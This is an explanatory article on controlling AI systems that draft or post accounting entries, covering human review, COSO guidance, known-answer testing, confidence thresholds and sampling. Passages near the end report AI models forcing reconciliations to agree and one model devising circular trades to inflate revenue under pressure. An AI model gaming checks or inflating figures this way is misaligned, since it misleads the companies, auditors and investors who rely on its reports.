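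The second reviewer opens the contract and finds that it runs from 1 October to 30 September. They divide $120,000 by 12 to get $10,000 a month, or $30,000 for the three months in this financial year. They change the debit from software expense to prepaid software, schedule the monthly expense entries, and save the calculation with a link to the contract. The system keeps the AI's original draft next to the corrected one.

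The second review might take a few minutes longer, but an auditor can repeat it and see that it changed the result. If the AI had proposed the right treatment, the saved calculation would still be some evidence that the reviewer considered the contract's length. A company probably wouldn't want this much work for an $80 phone bill. It could require the full check only for invoices above a certain amount or covering more than one month, if it can reliably identify them.

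### How a $100,000 threshold misses a $90,000 error

Suppose the first reviewer approved the entry, and the company relies on a manager to catch mistakes later. The manager compares software expense with the budget and investigates any difference above $100,000. The budget correctly allows $10,000 a month for this subscription, and other software spending is exactly on budget.

| Period compared | Budget | Recorded | Difference | Does the manager investigate? |
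|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | $10,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 over | Yes |
| November | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 under | No |
| December | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 under | No |
| October to December | $30,000 | $120,000 | $90,000 over | No |

A monthly review would catch the error in October, but a quarterly review would miss it because the two months with no recorded expense bring the difference below the threshold. The monthly review could also miss it if another team underspent its software budget by $20,000 that month, since the total would then be only $90,000 over budget.

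The threshold may be reasonable if $90,000 is a small amount for the company. But the test in the PCAOB's alert is whether a review could detect errors that are material "individually or in combination." The alert's example is a business with four branches, where each branch's controller investigates differences above a set amount. Suppose the controllers review their figures quarterly with a $100,000 threshold, $300,000 is material for the company as a whole, and all four branches make the same $90,000 mistake. No controller investigates, and the financial statements contain a material error of $360,000.

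A $50,000 threshold would catch all four errors, though the controllers would have to investigate more harmless differences. The threshold wouldn't help if the comparison itself was wrong. For example, if a branch expensed a similar annual invoice last October, comparing this quarter with the same quarter last year would show no difference. The PCAOB staff therefore want auditors to evaluate whether both the expected figures and the threshold are appropriate.

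### What inspectors have found

PCAOB inspectors have often found that auditors relied on company reviews without finding out what the reviewers did. The 2013 alert describes 309 audits, drawn from the 2010 inspections, that covered both financial statements and internal control. In 46 of them (15%), the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on internal control. In 39 of those, it also lacked enough for its opinion on the financial statements. Inadequate testing of management review controls was a frequent problem.

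The PCAOB (2012) listed likely causes, including staff losses and the resulting workload, insufficient training, and poor communication with the audit firm's own IT specialists. The communication problem could easily recur when an AI system prepares the entries that a company's accountants review.

Recent inspections found the same problem. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) reports serious deficiencies in eight of the 64 audits reviewed, meaning the auditor lacked enough evidence for at least one of its opinions. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) reports them in six of 64. In five of these 14 deficient audits, the firm "did not evaluate the specific review procedures" behind a control it had chosen to test.

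In one of KPMG's cases, which is similar to the software example, a company compared the costs it had recorded as long-term assets with its budget. KPMG selected this review for testing but didn't evaluate how the person responsible investigated the differences. In another case, a company reviewed its actual inventory costs, and KPMG didn't evaluate how the reviewers decided which costs to record as part of an asset.

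These findings show that auditors sometimes accept a company's review without enough evidence, but not that the review itself failed, because inspectors work mainly from the auditor's files and have no direct access to the company's management or books. Inspectors also select most audits for inspection because the audits look risky, so the failure rate among all audits is probably lower. None of the five findings concerns AI.

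The share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The post calculates that chance alone would produce the latest fall about once in 14,000 times, but argues that better auditing is unlikely to explain all of it. The PCAOB may have become more lenient after the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget, though the post acknowledges that this is speculation because the inspection process is confidential. The PCAOB also cautions that results from different years may not be comparable. The fall is therefore weak evidence that auditors have become much better at testing reviews.

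### Where the comparison with a junior breaks down

Supporters of human review accept that it becomes weaker when AI replaces the preparer instead of helping one. BDO calls for more audit attention in that case because only one person checks the entry. Suppose a preparer and a reviewer would each independently catch 80% of the AI's errors. Of 100 wrong drafts, the preparer would miss 20, and the reviewer would miss four of those. Without the preparer, the reviewer would miss 20. The real difference would be smaller if both people tended to miss the same errors, but the company would still need a better review to make up for losing the preparer's check.

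Junior accountants also show reviewers where they are unsure by leaving a field blank, asking a question or writing a hesitant explanation, and an experienced reviewer spends more time there. *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send* (Farrell, 2026) argues that AI "severs confidence from correctness", so weak areas are harder to find because all of the output looks excellent. Some accounting agents ask for help when they can't classify an invoice, but they won't do so for the $120,000 invoice if they confidently choose the wrong account.

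Reviewers have weaknesses too. Fogarty and colleagues warn that pressure to meet a profit target can lead a reviewer to discount negative information. The AI's error in the software example lowers this year's profit, so a manager under that pressure has a strong reason to find it. The same manager might look less closely at an entry that raises this year's profit by wrongly recording a current expense as a prepaid cost.

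A good reviewer can also miss an error because the system doesn't show them what they need. BDO tells controllers to establish what the reviewer can see and whether anyone can change the data. If the approval screen shows only the AI's summary, such as "software subscription, $120,000, matches invoice", the reviewer has no reason to suspect a prepaid cost. Adding the service dates would help only if the AI extracted them correctly. The PCAOB (2026) found a similar gap in one of Deloitte's audits. Deloitte tested controls over revenue that depended on the dates when contracts took effect, but didn't test controls over the accuracy of those dates.

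Reviewers can avoid some of this risk by opening the original contract for each entry they examine closely, but many companies will want the AI to choose those entries. If the AI groups the $120,000 invoice with routine items for quick approval, even an excellent reviewer may never open the contract. The company then needs evidence that the AI sorts invoices correctly.

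## The case for testing the AI system as part of the control

Supporters of testing the AI system, who don't object to human review, argue that once management depends on the system's output, the system is part of the control, and the company needs evidence that it works. A reviewer's signature can't provide that evidence, because the reviewer never opened the invoices that the AI classed as routine, so someone has to test how the AI sorts invoices.

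### COSO's guidance of February 2026

*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (COSO, 2026) states this view most fully. Five professional bodies in accounting, auditing and finance sponsor COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. Three accounting professors wrote the guidance with Jason Guthrie of the audit firm EY and Jason Pikoos, a finance director at Meta.

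The guidance explains how to apply COSO's 2013 control framework to generative AI. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the guidance is neither a new framework nor an update to the old one, and that it doesn't cover every risk or control. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises against treating it as a "prescriptive rulebook." A company can choose other controls without breaking a rule. But the large audit firms have all studied the guidance, so a company that ignores it should expect questions.

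COSO notes that generative models produce likely answers, which can be "confidently wrong", so it wants controls to treat their outputs as "claims requiring validation." In the software example, "software expense, $120,000" is a claim that the whole cost belongs to this year, but the contract shows that it doesn't. COSO also advises companies to ask first whether they need generative AI for the task. If a supplier sells only annual subscriptions, a fixed rule that records its invoices as prepaid software may be enough.

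### When management relies on the AI

How much evidence a company needs depends on what COSO calls AI reliance. Under its working definition, reliance exists when management depends on AI output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. COSO explains this with a pair of examples:

- **Reliance:** AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output.
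- **Non-reliance:** AI suggests the matches, but the control owner repeats the matching on all or a sample of the items, then documents the review and approval.

Both cases end with a person's approval, but they differ in whether that person has any evidence that didn't come from the AI. A single approval can also combine the two. The hurried reviewer in the last section checked the total independently but relied on the AI for the account.

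The words "or a sample" leave a gap. Suppose the AI suggests 1,000 matches, 20 of them wrong, and the control owner repeats 25 chosen at random. The sample has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. If it contains none, the owner approves all 1,000, and the only evidence for 975 of them is the AI's output and a small test that it passed. COSO would still call this non-reliance. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes reliance as using the output without "sufficiently" repeating or independently validating the work. The word "sufficiently", which isn't in COSO's definition, deals with the problem better because a sample of 25 may not be sufficient.

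Where reliance exists, COSO expects the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. It lists:

- the prompt (the instructions given to the model), the configuration and the model version
- a clear reason for the choice of sample, and a record of how people resolved exceptions
- enough retained evidence to support the control's design and operation

For the software invoice, the first item would show whether anyone had told the AI to look for service periods. The configuration might include the confidence score below which a draft goes to a person. The model version would show whether an earlier test still applies.

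COSO wants this documentation to be proportionate and describes the aim as "traceability, not paperwork". EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* states that documentation for an AI-assisted judgement must exist within the reporting period in which the company relies on it. COSO's guidance sets no such deadline, but EY's advice is sensible because a company that waits until February to document an October entry may find that its supplier has retired the model that drafted it.

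### Testing against known answers

Nobody can read a generative model's reasoning the way a programmer reads a fixed rule. FEI, an association of finance executives and one of COSO's sponsors, therefore proposes testing the model's results rather than its inner workings. Its framework, written by controllers and chief accounting officers from large US companies, recommends human review, tests against known answers, comparison with a second model, and monitoring. COSO lists the same four methods and adds independent validation by an outside party.

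To test the AI against known answers, the company selects past invoices, an accountant works out the right entry for each from the source documents, the AI drafts entries for the same invoices without access to the answers, and someone compares the two sets. The accountant can't copy the answers from the ledger because it may contain mistakes. If the company has always wrongly expensed its annual subscriptions, an AI that repeats the mistake would be marked correct.

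The AI also must not have access to the test answers. KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) recommends separating test data from the data used to train a model. If an agent looks up past invoices, the tester also has to remove the test entries from the history it can search.

Suppose a company tests 500 past entries worth $4 million in total, and an error of $300,000 in its profit would be material.

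| Type of invoice | Entries | Correct | Accuracy by count | Total value | Value of correct entries | Accuracy by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-month bills | 480 | 476 | 99.2% | $2,800,000 | $2,799,000 | 99.96% |
| Annual contracts | 20 | 19 | 95% | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 495 | 99% | $4,000,000 | $3,519,000 | 88% |

The AI scored 99%, but one of its five errors is material. Four are $250 bills that it assigned to the wrong expense account, which doesn't affect profit. The fifth is a $480,000 annual contract that began on 1 October. The AI expensed all of it, although only $120,000 belongs to this year, which makes profit $360,000 too low.

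Accuracy by value gives a better warning here, but it can also mislead. If the 500 entries had been worth $40 million, accuracy by value would have been 98.8% with the same five errors. The company needs to see the results for each type of invoice and the size of the largest error.

The test also provides little evidence about annual contracts, because it includes only 20. If the AI got one in five annual contracts wrong, it would still make at most one mistake in a random sample of 20 about 7% of the time. A better test would include more annual contracts, especially large ones, even though they are a small share of the company's invoices.

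### Comparing the AI with something else

A test on past entries can't catch an error in today's invoice, so a company can compare each draft with a fixed calculation or a second model's output.

For the software invoice, ordinary software can use a fixed calculation to work out this year's share from the price and service dates, then send any draft with a different figure to a person. This catches the wrong account every time, provided the dates are right. If the AI misread the service period as one month, the calculation would confirm its mistake.

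A second model can read the invoice itself, and the company can treat any disagreement as an exception. This helps less if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each gets 5% of annual contracts wrong. Out of 1,000 contracts, both would be wrong on two or three if their errors were independent. If the same confusing invoices misled both models, they could both be wrong on as many as 50, and might well give the same wrong answer. Even models from different suppliers may have been trained on similar data, so a company should measure how often they fail together before it treats agreement as evidence that an answer is right.

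### Approving changes and retesting

Test results apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. COSO wants companies to manage prompts, thresholds and data connections as they would other controlled settings, with a version history, an approval process and a way to restore the previous version. It also wants them to separate the people who can configure the AI from those who approve its output. That would make it harder for a finance director to raise reported profit by quietly changing an instruction.

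KPMG's 2024 guide recommends testing and approving changes before they go live. Suppose that after the failed test, the company tells the AI to treat every subscription above $50,000 as a prepaid cost. The AI now handles the $480,000 contract correctly, but rerunning all 500 entries may show that it also treats a $60,000 bill for one month's data subscription as prepaid. Retesting only the entry that failed would miss this error. The company also needs some test entries that it never uses to adjust the prompt, because anyone can eventually get a prompt to pass a particular set of 500.

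The supplier can also change the system, sometimes without the customer noticing. COSO suggests contract terms that require notice of updates, or independent verification after them. KPMG's guide suggests that the accounting manager review the supplier's statements about each update. Neither step replaces a retest, because an update that improves general accuracy may make the system less accurate on one company's annual contracts.

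COSO gives an example of a legal team that used AI to find clauses in contracts. A supplier's update made the system worse at reading scanned text. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, the faulty version could already have been running for almost three months. A company that closes its books monthly would want to rerun its test before using an updated version, or at least before the next close.

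### Watching for drift

Accuracy can also fall when nobody changes the system. This is called drift, and it often happens because the business changes, for example when a supplier redesigns its invoices or a department starts buying annual contracts instead of monthly ones. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* warns that drift can make the system less reliable without triggering an obvious alert.

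To detect this kind of drift, the company needs an accountant to check fresh samples of live entries against the source documents. Rerunning the original 500 entries won't detect it, because they come from before the business changed, but it can still show whether an update has changed the model.

Deloitte suggests monitoring transaction volume, transaction size and the percentage of drafts that people override. These measures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If reviewers overrode 6% of drafts in January and 1% in June, the AI may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the drafts. The company can find out which happened only by testing fresh samples of the AI's work.

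Auditors will probably want to see this work. Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026) write in *AI for ICFR* that external auditors "will not stop at initial validation" and will look for evidence that management found and corrected problems throughout the period. For systems that people only monitor, they list exception logs, records of changes to thresholds, and proof that someone resolved alerts promptly. All three work for Crowe, an accounting firm that sells help with AI governance, so they have a commercial reason to predict demanding audits.

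### What a SOC 1 report can cover

A company that buys its AI from a supplier can't inspect the supplier's controls itself. It usually relies on a SOC 1 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent auditor reports on the supplier's controls that matter to its customers' financial reporting. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls, while a Type 2 report also includes tests of whether they worked over a period. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, a report without such tests provides no evidence of operating effectiveness, so a customer that relies on the AI needs a Type 2 report.

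Under AS 2201, the customer's auditor should consider the period the report covers, the applications and controls within its scope, and the results. Each can be a problem when the system uses AI. For example, the report might cover the twelve months to 30 September when the customer's year ends on 31 December. If the supplier replaces its model in November, the auditor has to ask management about changes since September and may need more evidence.

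A bigger problem is that a supplier's SOC 1 report can leave out the controls of companies the supplier depends on. The 2024 report for ContractPodAI (2025), a contract-management software company, excludes a subcontractor's controls, although some of the report's control objectives depend on those controls and on the customers' own. The report for an accounting product that runs on another company's model could have the same gap. Customers would then learn that the supplier manages passwords and software changes properly, but not whether the model can recognise an annual contract.

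Including the model provider's controls might not settle this either, because a provider can approve and record every update and still release a model that codes invoices badly. Audit firms are still working out when a supplier's AI belongs in a SOC examination, a topic in KPMG's webcast *The future of SOC reporting*.

New forms of assurance may help eventually. The AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 reports and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). But SOC 2 reports cover matters such as security and privacy, and aren't designed for financial reporting. The AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). A general certificate wouldn't establish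 whether a particular company's entries are right.

The customer doesn't have to wait for any of these. AS 2201 also lets the auditor test the customer's own controls over the supplier's work, such as independently repeating selected items or reconciling the output with source documents. The 500-entry test is one such control. It needs no access to the model and covers the invoices the company receives. It can't show who has access to the supplier's systems, so the SOC 1 report is still useful for that.

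### Two practical objections

Passing a single test is limited evidence, because the same model may give a different answer tomorrow. If the AI handles the $480,000 contract correctly nine times out of ten, it will probably pass a single test. Five independent runs would expose the fault 41% of the time, and 20 runs would expose it 88% of the time. The company can run repeated tests on the few cases where an error would be material and back them up with a fixed calculation. Variation between runs matters less for small bills. Each live invoice normally goes through the system once, so a large enough random sample of live entries measures the overall error rate, whatever the cause of the errors.

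Variation and updates do make testing more expensive. AS 2201 allows auditors to rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the relevant IT general controls work. The standard describes this approach as especially effective for purchased software that customers can't modify and that is unlikely to change. Customers can't modify hosted AI either, but the supplier may change it often. An agent that uses past invoices also has new data after every posting. Its owner will have to repeat tests that the owner of a fixed rule might perform once every few years.

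Smaller companies may not have the resources for this testing, and FEI's framework comes mainly from people at very large companies. But smaller companies may not need the test. If an accountant takes five minutes to work out the right entry for an invoice, preparing the answers for a 500-entry test would take about 42 hours. A company with 40 invoices a month could check all of a year's invoices in 40 hours, and then it wouldn't need to justify relying on the AI. For a company with 40,000 invoices a year, checking every one would take more than 3,300 hours, far longer than preparing the test.

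AS 2201 also lets auditors of smaller companies accept alternative controls where there are too few staff to divide duties, and less formal documentation where they can combine it with observation or re-performance. The hardest case is a company with too many invoices to check them all and nobody who knows how to design a test. Its best option may be to limit what the AI handles, for example by having people handle annual contracts.

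### Whether a control with a known error rate can be effective

A company that has tested its AI knows that some of the entries will be wrong. Under AS 2201, the auditor can still consider the control effective, because an individual control "does not necessarily have to operate without any deviation." Human reviewers also make mistakes, and few companies have measured how often.

A reviewer who forgets to open a contract hasn't performed the control as designed, but an AI system with an expected error rate of 1% is working as the company expected when it gets one invoice in a hundred wrong. The auditor therefore has to treat the system's errors as a question about the control's design, and ask whether a system with that error rate, together with the company's other controls, can prevent or detect a material misstatement.

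The error rate alone doesn't determine whether the errors are material. At 1%, a company with 40,000 invoices can expect 400 wrong entries. If each one misstates profit by $50, they add up to at most $20,000, far below the $300,000 materiality threshold. If all 400 are for annual contracts and each puts $9,000 in the wrong year, the total is $3.6 million. These errors would all misstate profit in the same direction, so they wouldn't cancel out.

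COSO suggests that the definition of a control failure "may need to evolve" for this reason. It expects companies to replace a single pass-or-fail result with tolerance ranges for several measures, such as accuracy, bias, data leakage and how often the model changes. This appears under the heading "Looking ahead" and is a prediction about practice, not an accepted test of effectiveness. It doesn't change the definition of a material weakness.

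COSO's examples of measures don't include the one that matters most for the accounts, the possible misstatement in dollars. For the company with the 500-entry test, useful limits might be:

- an error rate of no more than 2% on single-month bills
- an estimated total misstatement of less than $150,000 a year, half the material amount
- a person's check of the contract for every invoice above $50,000 that might cover more than one month

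The last limit matters because an acceptable average doesn't make up for a single $360,000 error. The company should also set its limits before it sees the results, or it could adjust them until the system passes.

If a test result falls outside the limits, the company has to do more than improve the prompt. According to KPMG's 2026 summary, a problem with an AI system's design or output may also be a control deficiency, which management has to evaluate. After the failed test, the company would have to search its live entries for other annual contracts that the AI had expensed. If the results stay within the limits, the company has evidence that the AI handles small, single-month bills reliably, and it may reasonably ask why a person still has to approve each one.

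## The case for posting routine entries without individual approval

If tests show that an AI system codes small, single-month bills correctly, approving each one adds little. Supporters of automatic posting argue that individual approval can even do harm, because it takes time reviewers need for the few entries that could misstate the accounts. They would give the system limited authority to post, much as a company lets a branch manager spend up to a set amount. People would set the limits, handle the exceptions and check whole account balances.

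### Where reviewers spend their time

If a company has 40,000 invoices a year and 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, reviewers who approve every entry have 90 seconds for each, which is enough to match a total but not to read a contract. If the AI instead posts 36,000 routine bills and reviewers spend 100 hours checking a sample of them afterwards, they have 13.5 minutes for each of the other 4,000 invoices. That is enough time to read a contract and find, for example, that a $120,000 software subscription runs for twelve months.

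The benefit disappears if the company cuts the reviewers' hours from 1,000 to 200 and keeps the sample. The 4,000 harder invoices then get 90 seconds each, as before, and nobody looks at most of the others.

Companies already let accounting software post some entries automatically. For example, it can post monthly depreciation, the gradual expensing of an asset such as a machine, from a schedule that someone approved once. A generative model is less consistent than a fixed schedule, so a company needs to set tighter limits on it and keep checking what it posts.

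### Deciding what the AI may post

Elggren and colleagues at Crowe sort uses of AI in financial reporting into three risk tiers. Each higher tier keeps the controls of the tier below it and adds more.

| Tier | Typical work | Examples | What people do | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high risk | Material effect on the accounts, with judgement and estimates | Manual journal entries, fair value estimates, forecasts | Approve the output before anyone uses it | Tier 2 controls and real-time review |
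| 2, moderate risk | Structured work with some judgement | Accruals for supplier bills, reconciliations | Monitor the process and step in on exceptions | Tier 3 controls, sampling, exception-rate monitoring and periodic reassessment |
| 3, low risk | Objective tasks that are easy to check | Data extraction, help with matching and classification | Set the rules and periodically look for exceptions | Change management, logging, approval and drift analysis |

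The tiers are a reasonable start, but they sort kinds of work rather than individual entries, so the company still needs limits within each tier. Classification support is in tier 3, yet a classification mistake put $90,000 of the software invoice in the wrong year. Accruals are in tier 2, even though they reach the ledger as journal entries and manual journal entries are in tier 1.

Hopper's proposal in *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy* depends more on the size of the item. Routine cash sweeps and low-value transfers between group companies clear automatically, and people check a sample afterwards. Medium-risk items get two reviews, and material items always go to a person. Nobody approves individual items in the lowest tier, although Hopper sums up the approach as AI recommending and humans approving.

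INTHEBLACK, CPA Australia's magazine, reports advice to consider reversibility as well as materiality, autonomy and data sensitivity. A company can reverse a wrong entry before it publishes its accounts, but it may never recover money it has paid to a fraudulent supplier. Authority to post entries therefore shouldn't include authority to make payments. The purchasing flowchart in Uniqus' *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026) keeps payment approval separate from ledger posting. It also includes a three-way match, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of delivery. The software invoice could still pass that match, because the match doesn't check which account the invoice is posted to.

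Putting these ideas together, a first grant of authority might be quite narrow:

- The AI may post single-month bills of up to $2,000 from suppliers the company has paid before.
- It may post no more than $10,000 for one supplier in a month, so that a large cost can't pass as several small ones.
- It may not post accruals, prepaid costs or entries in a closed period.
- The authority lapses after three months unless the controller renews it on the evidence of a fresh sample.

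Few companies seem to have gone even this far. Elggren and colleagues write that agents that people only monitor are not yet widely used in financial processes, because ownership and governance are harder to define. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on the firm's work with large companies, describes AI as still "largely restricted" from journal entry processing but gives no figures on this point.

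### COSO's automatic-posting example

COSO describes a reconciliation agent that posts an item only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item doesn't trigger a policy exception. Everything else goes to a queue, with enough context for a person to review it.

The policy exceptions cover items that the company doesn't want posted without a person's approval, whatever the model's confidence score. An AI system might score "software expense" at 99% for the $120,000 invoice, but a rule that sends every invoice above $50,000 to a person would still apply.

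More than one person must approve any change to the threshold. The company logs the evidence for the change, checks a sample of the items posted afterwards for accuracy, and keeps monitoring the model's behaviour. COSO also recommends locking the configuration, keeping a full audit trail for unattended postings, and periodically repeating reconciliations by hand.

In another of COSO's examples, someone set a currency conversion wrongly at a centre that reconciles sales between group companies. The system flagged many matches as exceptions, which delayed the month-end close by two days but made it clear that something was wrong. If a wrong setting had let false matches through instead, it would have caused no delay, and the company might have found it only by sampling the posted items.

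### What a 95% confidence score means

A threshold of 95% is useful only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that the AI is right on about 95% of the items it scores at 95%. To check this, an accountant works out the correct answer for a large set of past items, groups the items by score, and compares each group's score with the share that the AI got right. If the AI got 100 of 1,000 items scored at 95% wrong, rather than the expected 50 or so, the scores are too high in that range.

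Scores can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong for one type of item. For example, if the AI gives 10,000 invoices a score of 99%, it should get about 100 wrong. Suppose 9,900 of them are single-month bills and 100 are annual contracts, and the AI gets 50 of each type wrong. The total matches the score, but half of the annual contracts are in the wrong account. As with accuracy, the company has to check calibration for each type separately, or keep annual contracts out of automatic posting.

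The right threshold also depends on how much an error costs. If a review costs $5 and would catch a mistake that costs $50 to fix later, automatic posting is cheaper whenever the chance of error is below 10%. If the mistake would cost $5,000, the chance has to be below 0.1%. A single threshold for all invoices is therefore too strict for phone bills or too loose for large contracts.

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) uses this kind of pricing to compare AI agents with fixed rules at finding errors in the tax filings of invented Brazilian companies. The price of a missed error depends on the fine or unpaid tax at stake, while a false alarm costs R$250 of an accountant's time. Adding an agent to the strongest set of rules found nine more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. On average, the combination was cheaper only if a false alarm cost less than about R$581, and even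 at R$250 the rules alone were cheaper in most test cases. The study is exploratory because one of its checks on the scoring failed, but it shows why a company should count the time its staff spend on false alarms.

### How thresholds loosen

A threshold can become too loose through a series of small changes. When the queue is long at month-end and the last change caused no visible trouble, someone proposes lowering the threshold again. COSO calls this "threshold creep" and lists it among the main risks of automated posting.

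The table shows the effect for a company with 3,000 invoices a month and perfectly calibrated scores. At each threshold, the AI posts everything with a higher score.

| Threshold | Entries posted automatically | Expected errors | Error rate, all posted entries | Error rate, newly added entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | Not applicable |
| 97% | 2,400 | 18 | 0.75% | 2% |
| 95% | 2,600 | 26 | 1% | 4% |
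| 90% | 2,800 | 41 | 1.5% | 7.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 99% to 90% increases automatic posting by 40% and quadruples the number of errors. The overall error rate still looks low because the 2,000 easy invoices dominate it. Among the last 200 invoices added, one in 13 is wrong. The people who approve a threshold change should see the error rate for the entries it would add, not only the new overall rate.

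COSO suggests tracking how often people reverse or override automatic postings. A rising rate is a useful warning, but a low rate may only mean that nobody is checking the postings.

### How many posted entries to check

Sampling after posting gives the company its own evidence of the error rate. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, a randomly chosen entry has a 1 − *p* chance of being right, and a sample of *n* entries has a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of containing no errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the company needs that figure to be 5% or less, which gives:

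*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

The sample needs 299 entries at an error rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%. At five minutes per entry, an accountant would take about 25 hours to check the smaller sample and about 250 to check the larger one. The 100 hours of sampling in the earlier example would be enough to check 299 entries every quarter.

If all 299 entries are correct, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. That still allows for almost 360 errors among 36,000 entries. This calculation assumes that the accountant recognises every error in the sample. An accountant who recognises only 80% of them would need to check 373 entries to have the same chance of finding an error.

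#### Rare large errors

A random sample is a poor way to find one large mistake. If a single $480,000 contract is in the wrong account among 36,000 entries, a sample of 299 has less than a 1% chance of including it. Sampling by value solves much of this problem. An auditor can keep a running total of the entries' dollar amounts and select the entry that brings the total to each additional $100,000. Any entry of $100,000 or more is certain to be in the sample, while a $500 bill has a 0.5% chance. This method is weaker at finding a large cost that the AI recorded as a small one, because small entries are less likely to be selected.

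#### The same small error many times

Sampling by value can also miss a small error that the AI repeats. Suppose it expenses 40 annual contracts of $12,000, all of which start on 1 October in a company whose year ends in December. Each entry puts $9,000 in the wrong year, so together they misstate profit by $360,000. A random sample of 299 from the 36,000 entries has about a 28% chance of including any of them.

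If the company can identify its annual contracts, it can sample them separately. With 200 such contracts, the error rate in that group is 20%, and 14 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a mistake. This works only if the company can identify the contracts without relying on the account the AI chose, since the error is that the AI chose the wrong account.

The kinds of mistakes AI models make are another reason to sample by type. In *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026), a test of accounting for crypto-assets, models used a wrong account in 2,328 of 4,248 runs and recorded an incorrect amount in only 198. In most of the runs with a wrong account, the entry had the right number of lines, so it would have looked complete. A check of amounts alone would miss most of these errors.

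### Entries that the AI never made

In one of COSO's cases, an accounting team used generative AI to accrue expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and stopped recording the monthly accrual.

If a supplier's services cost $30,000 a month, the January accounts should include a $30,000 expense even though the first quarterly invoice won't arrive until March. If the AI doesn't draft that accrual, no reviewer has an entry to approve or reject. A sample of posted entries can't include the missing accrual either, however large it is.

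The team found the omission through variance analysis, the kind of comparison a manager makes in a budget review. An account that normally shows $30,000 would have shown nothing. The discovery extended the month-end close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close, and thresholds that trigger an immediate investigation.

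Variance analysis would also miss this accrual if its threshold were too high, or if the expected figure came from the same model that had stopped forecasting a monthly cost. The case is strong evidence that companies need checks on whole balances, whether or not people approve entries, but weaker evidence for dropping approval, because a reviewer can still catch mistakes in the entries that do exist.

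### How accurately AI keeps the books

The best-known early test gave little support to automatic posting. In 2025, the research group Penrose built AccountingBench using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. AI models had to close the company's books month after month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant.

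After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Over the year, the difference grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they had understood the source data, then struggled to correct them, and the uncorrected errors led to more. Some models also forced reconciliations to agree instead of finding the cause of a difference. Forced reconciliations are a serious problem for automatic posting because a successful match may be what allows an entry to post without human approval.

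Those models are now out of date, but newer ones may also manipulate the figures under pressure. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), researchers at Sakana AI and KPMG's Japanese audit firm had six AI agents run a simulated coffee supply chain for 90 days. When the researchers pressured GPT-6 Astra to meet performance targets, it devised circular trades that inflated revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part in them. A company shouldn't judge a posting agent by how many exceptions it clears, since the agent could clear more by forcing matches.

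#### Difficult month-end work

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks from the month-end close of ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote and solved every task, and each model attempted each one eight times. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks completely right in at least one attempt, or more than 2.6% completely right in all eight.

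Goel's figure of 56% to 59% on 160 tasks probably comes from this test. If so, the percentage counts individual criteria rather than whole drafts. Most drafts contained at least one mistake, so reviewers would have to correct far more than the four in ten that the figure seems to imply.

One of the failures resembles the software example. A model had to check whether a law firm had correctly recorded costs it had advanced for clients. The model concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment because the ledger account and the supporting schedule both showed zero. But the cost was missing from both records, because the firm had expensed $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees that it should have recorded as an asset.

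These tasks are deliberately hard. The researchers chose them partly because three leading models had scored poorly on them, and each requires seven or eight files on average. The results are a good reason to keep accruals and reconciliations out of automatic posting, but they are little evidence on whether routine entries, such as a monthly phone bill, should be kept out too.

#### Simpler, better-defined tasks

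AI does much better when the task is clear. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor, which helped build APEX-Accounting, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of the benchmark's tasks. The accountants scored about 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

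This undermines the assumption that it is safer to have a person do the work, but it doesn't establish that the model's error rate is low enough for unattended posting. The 20 correct answers came from four tasks. Even if they had come from 20 different tasks, they would be compatible with an error rate of almost 14% under the sampling formula.

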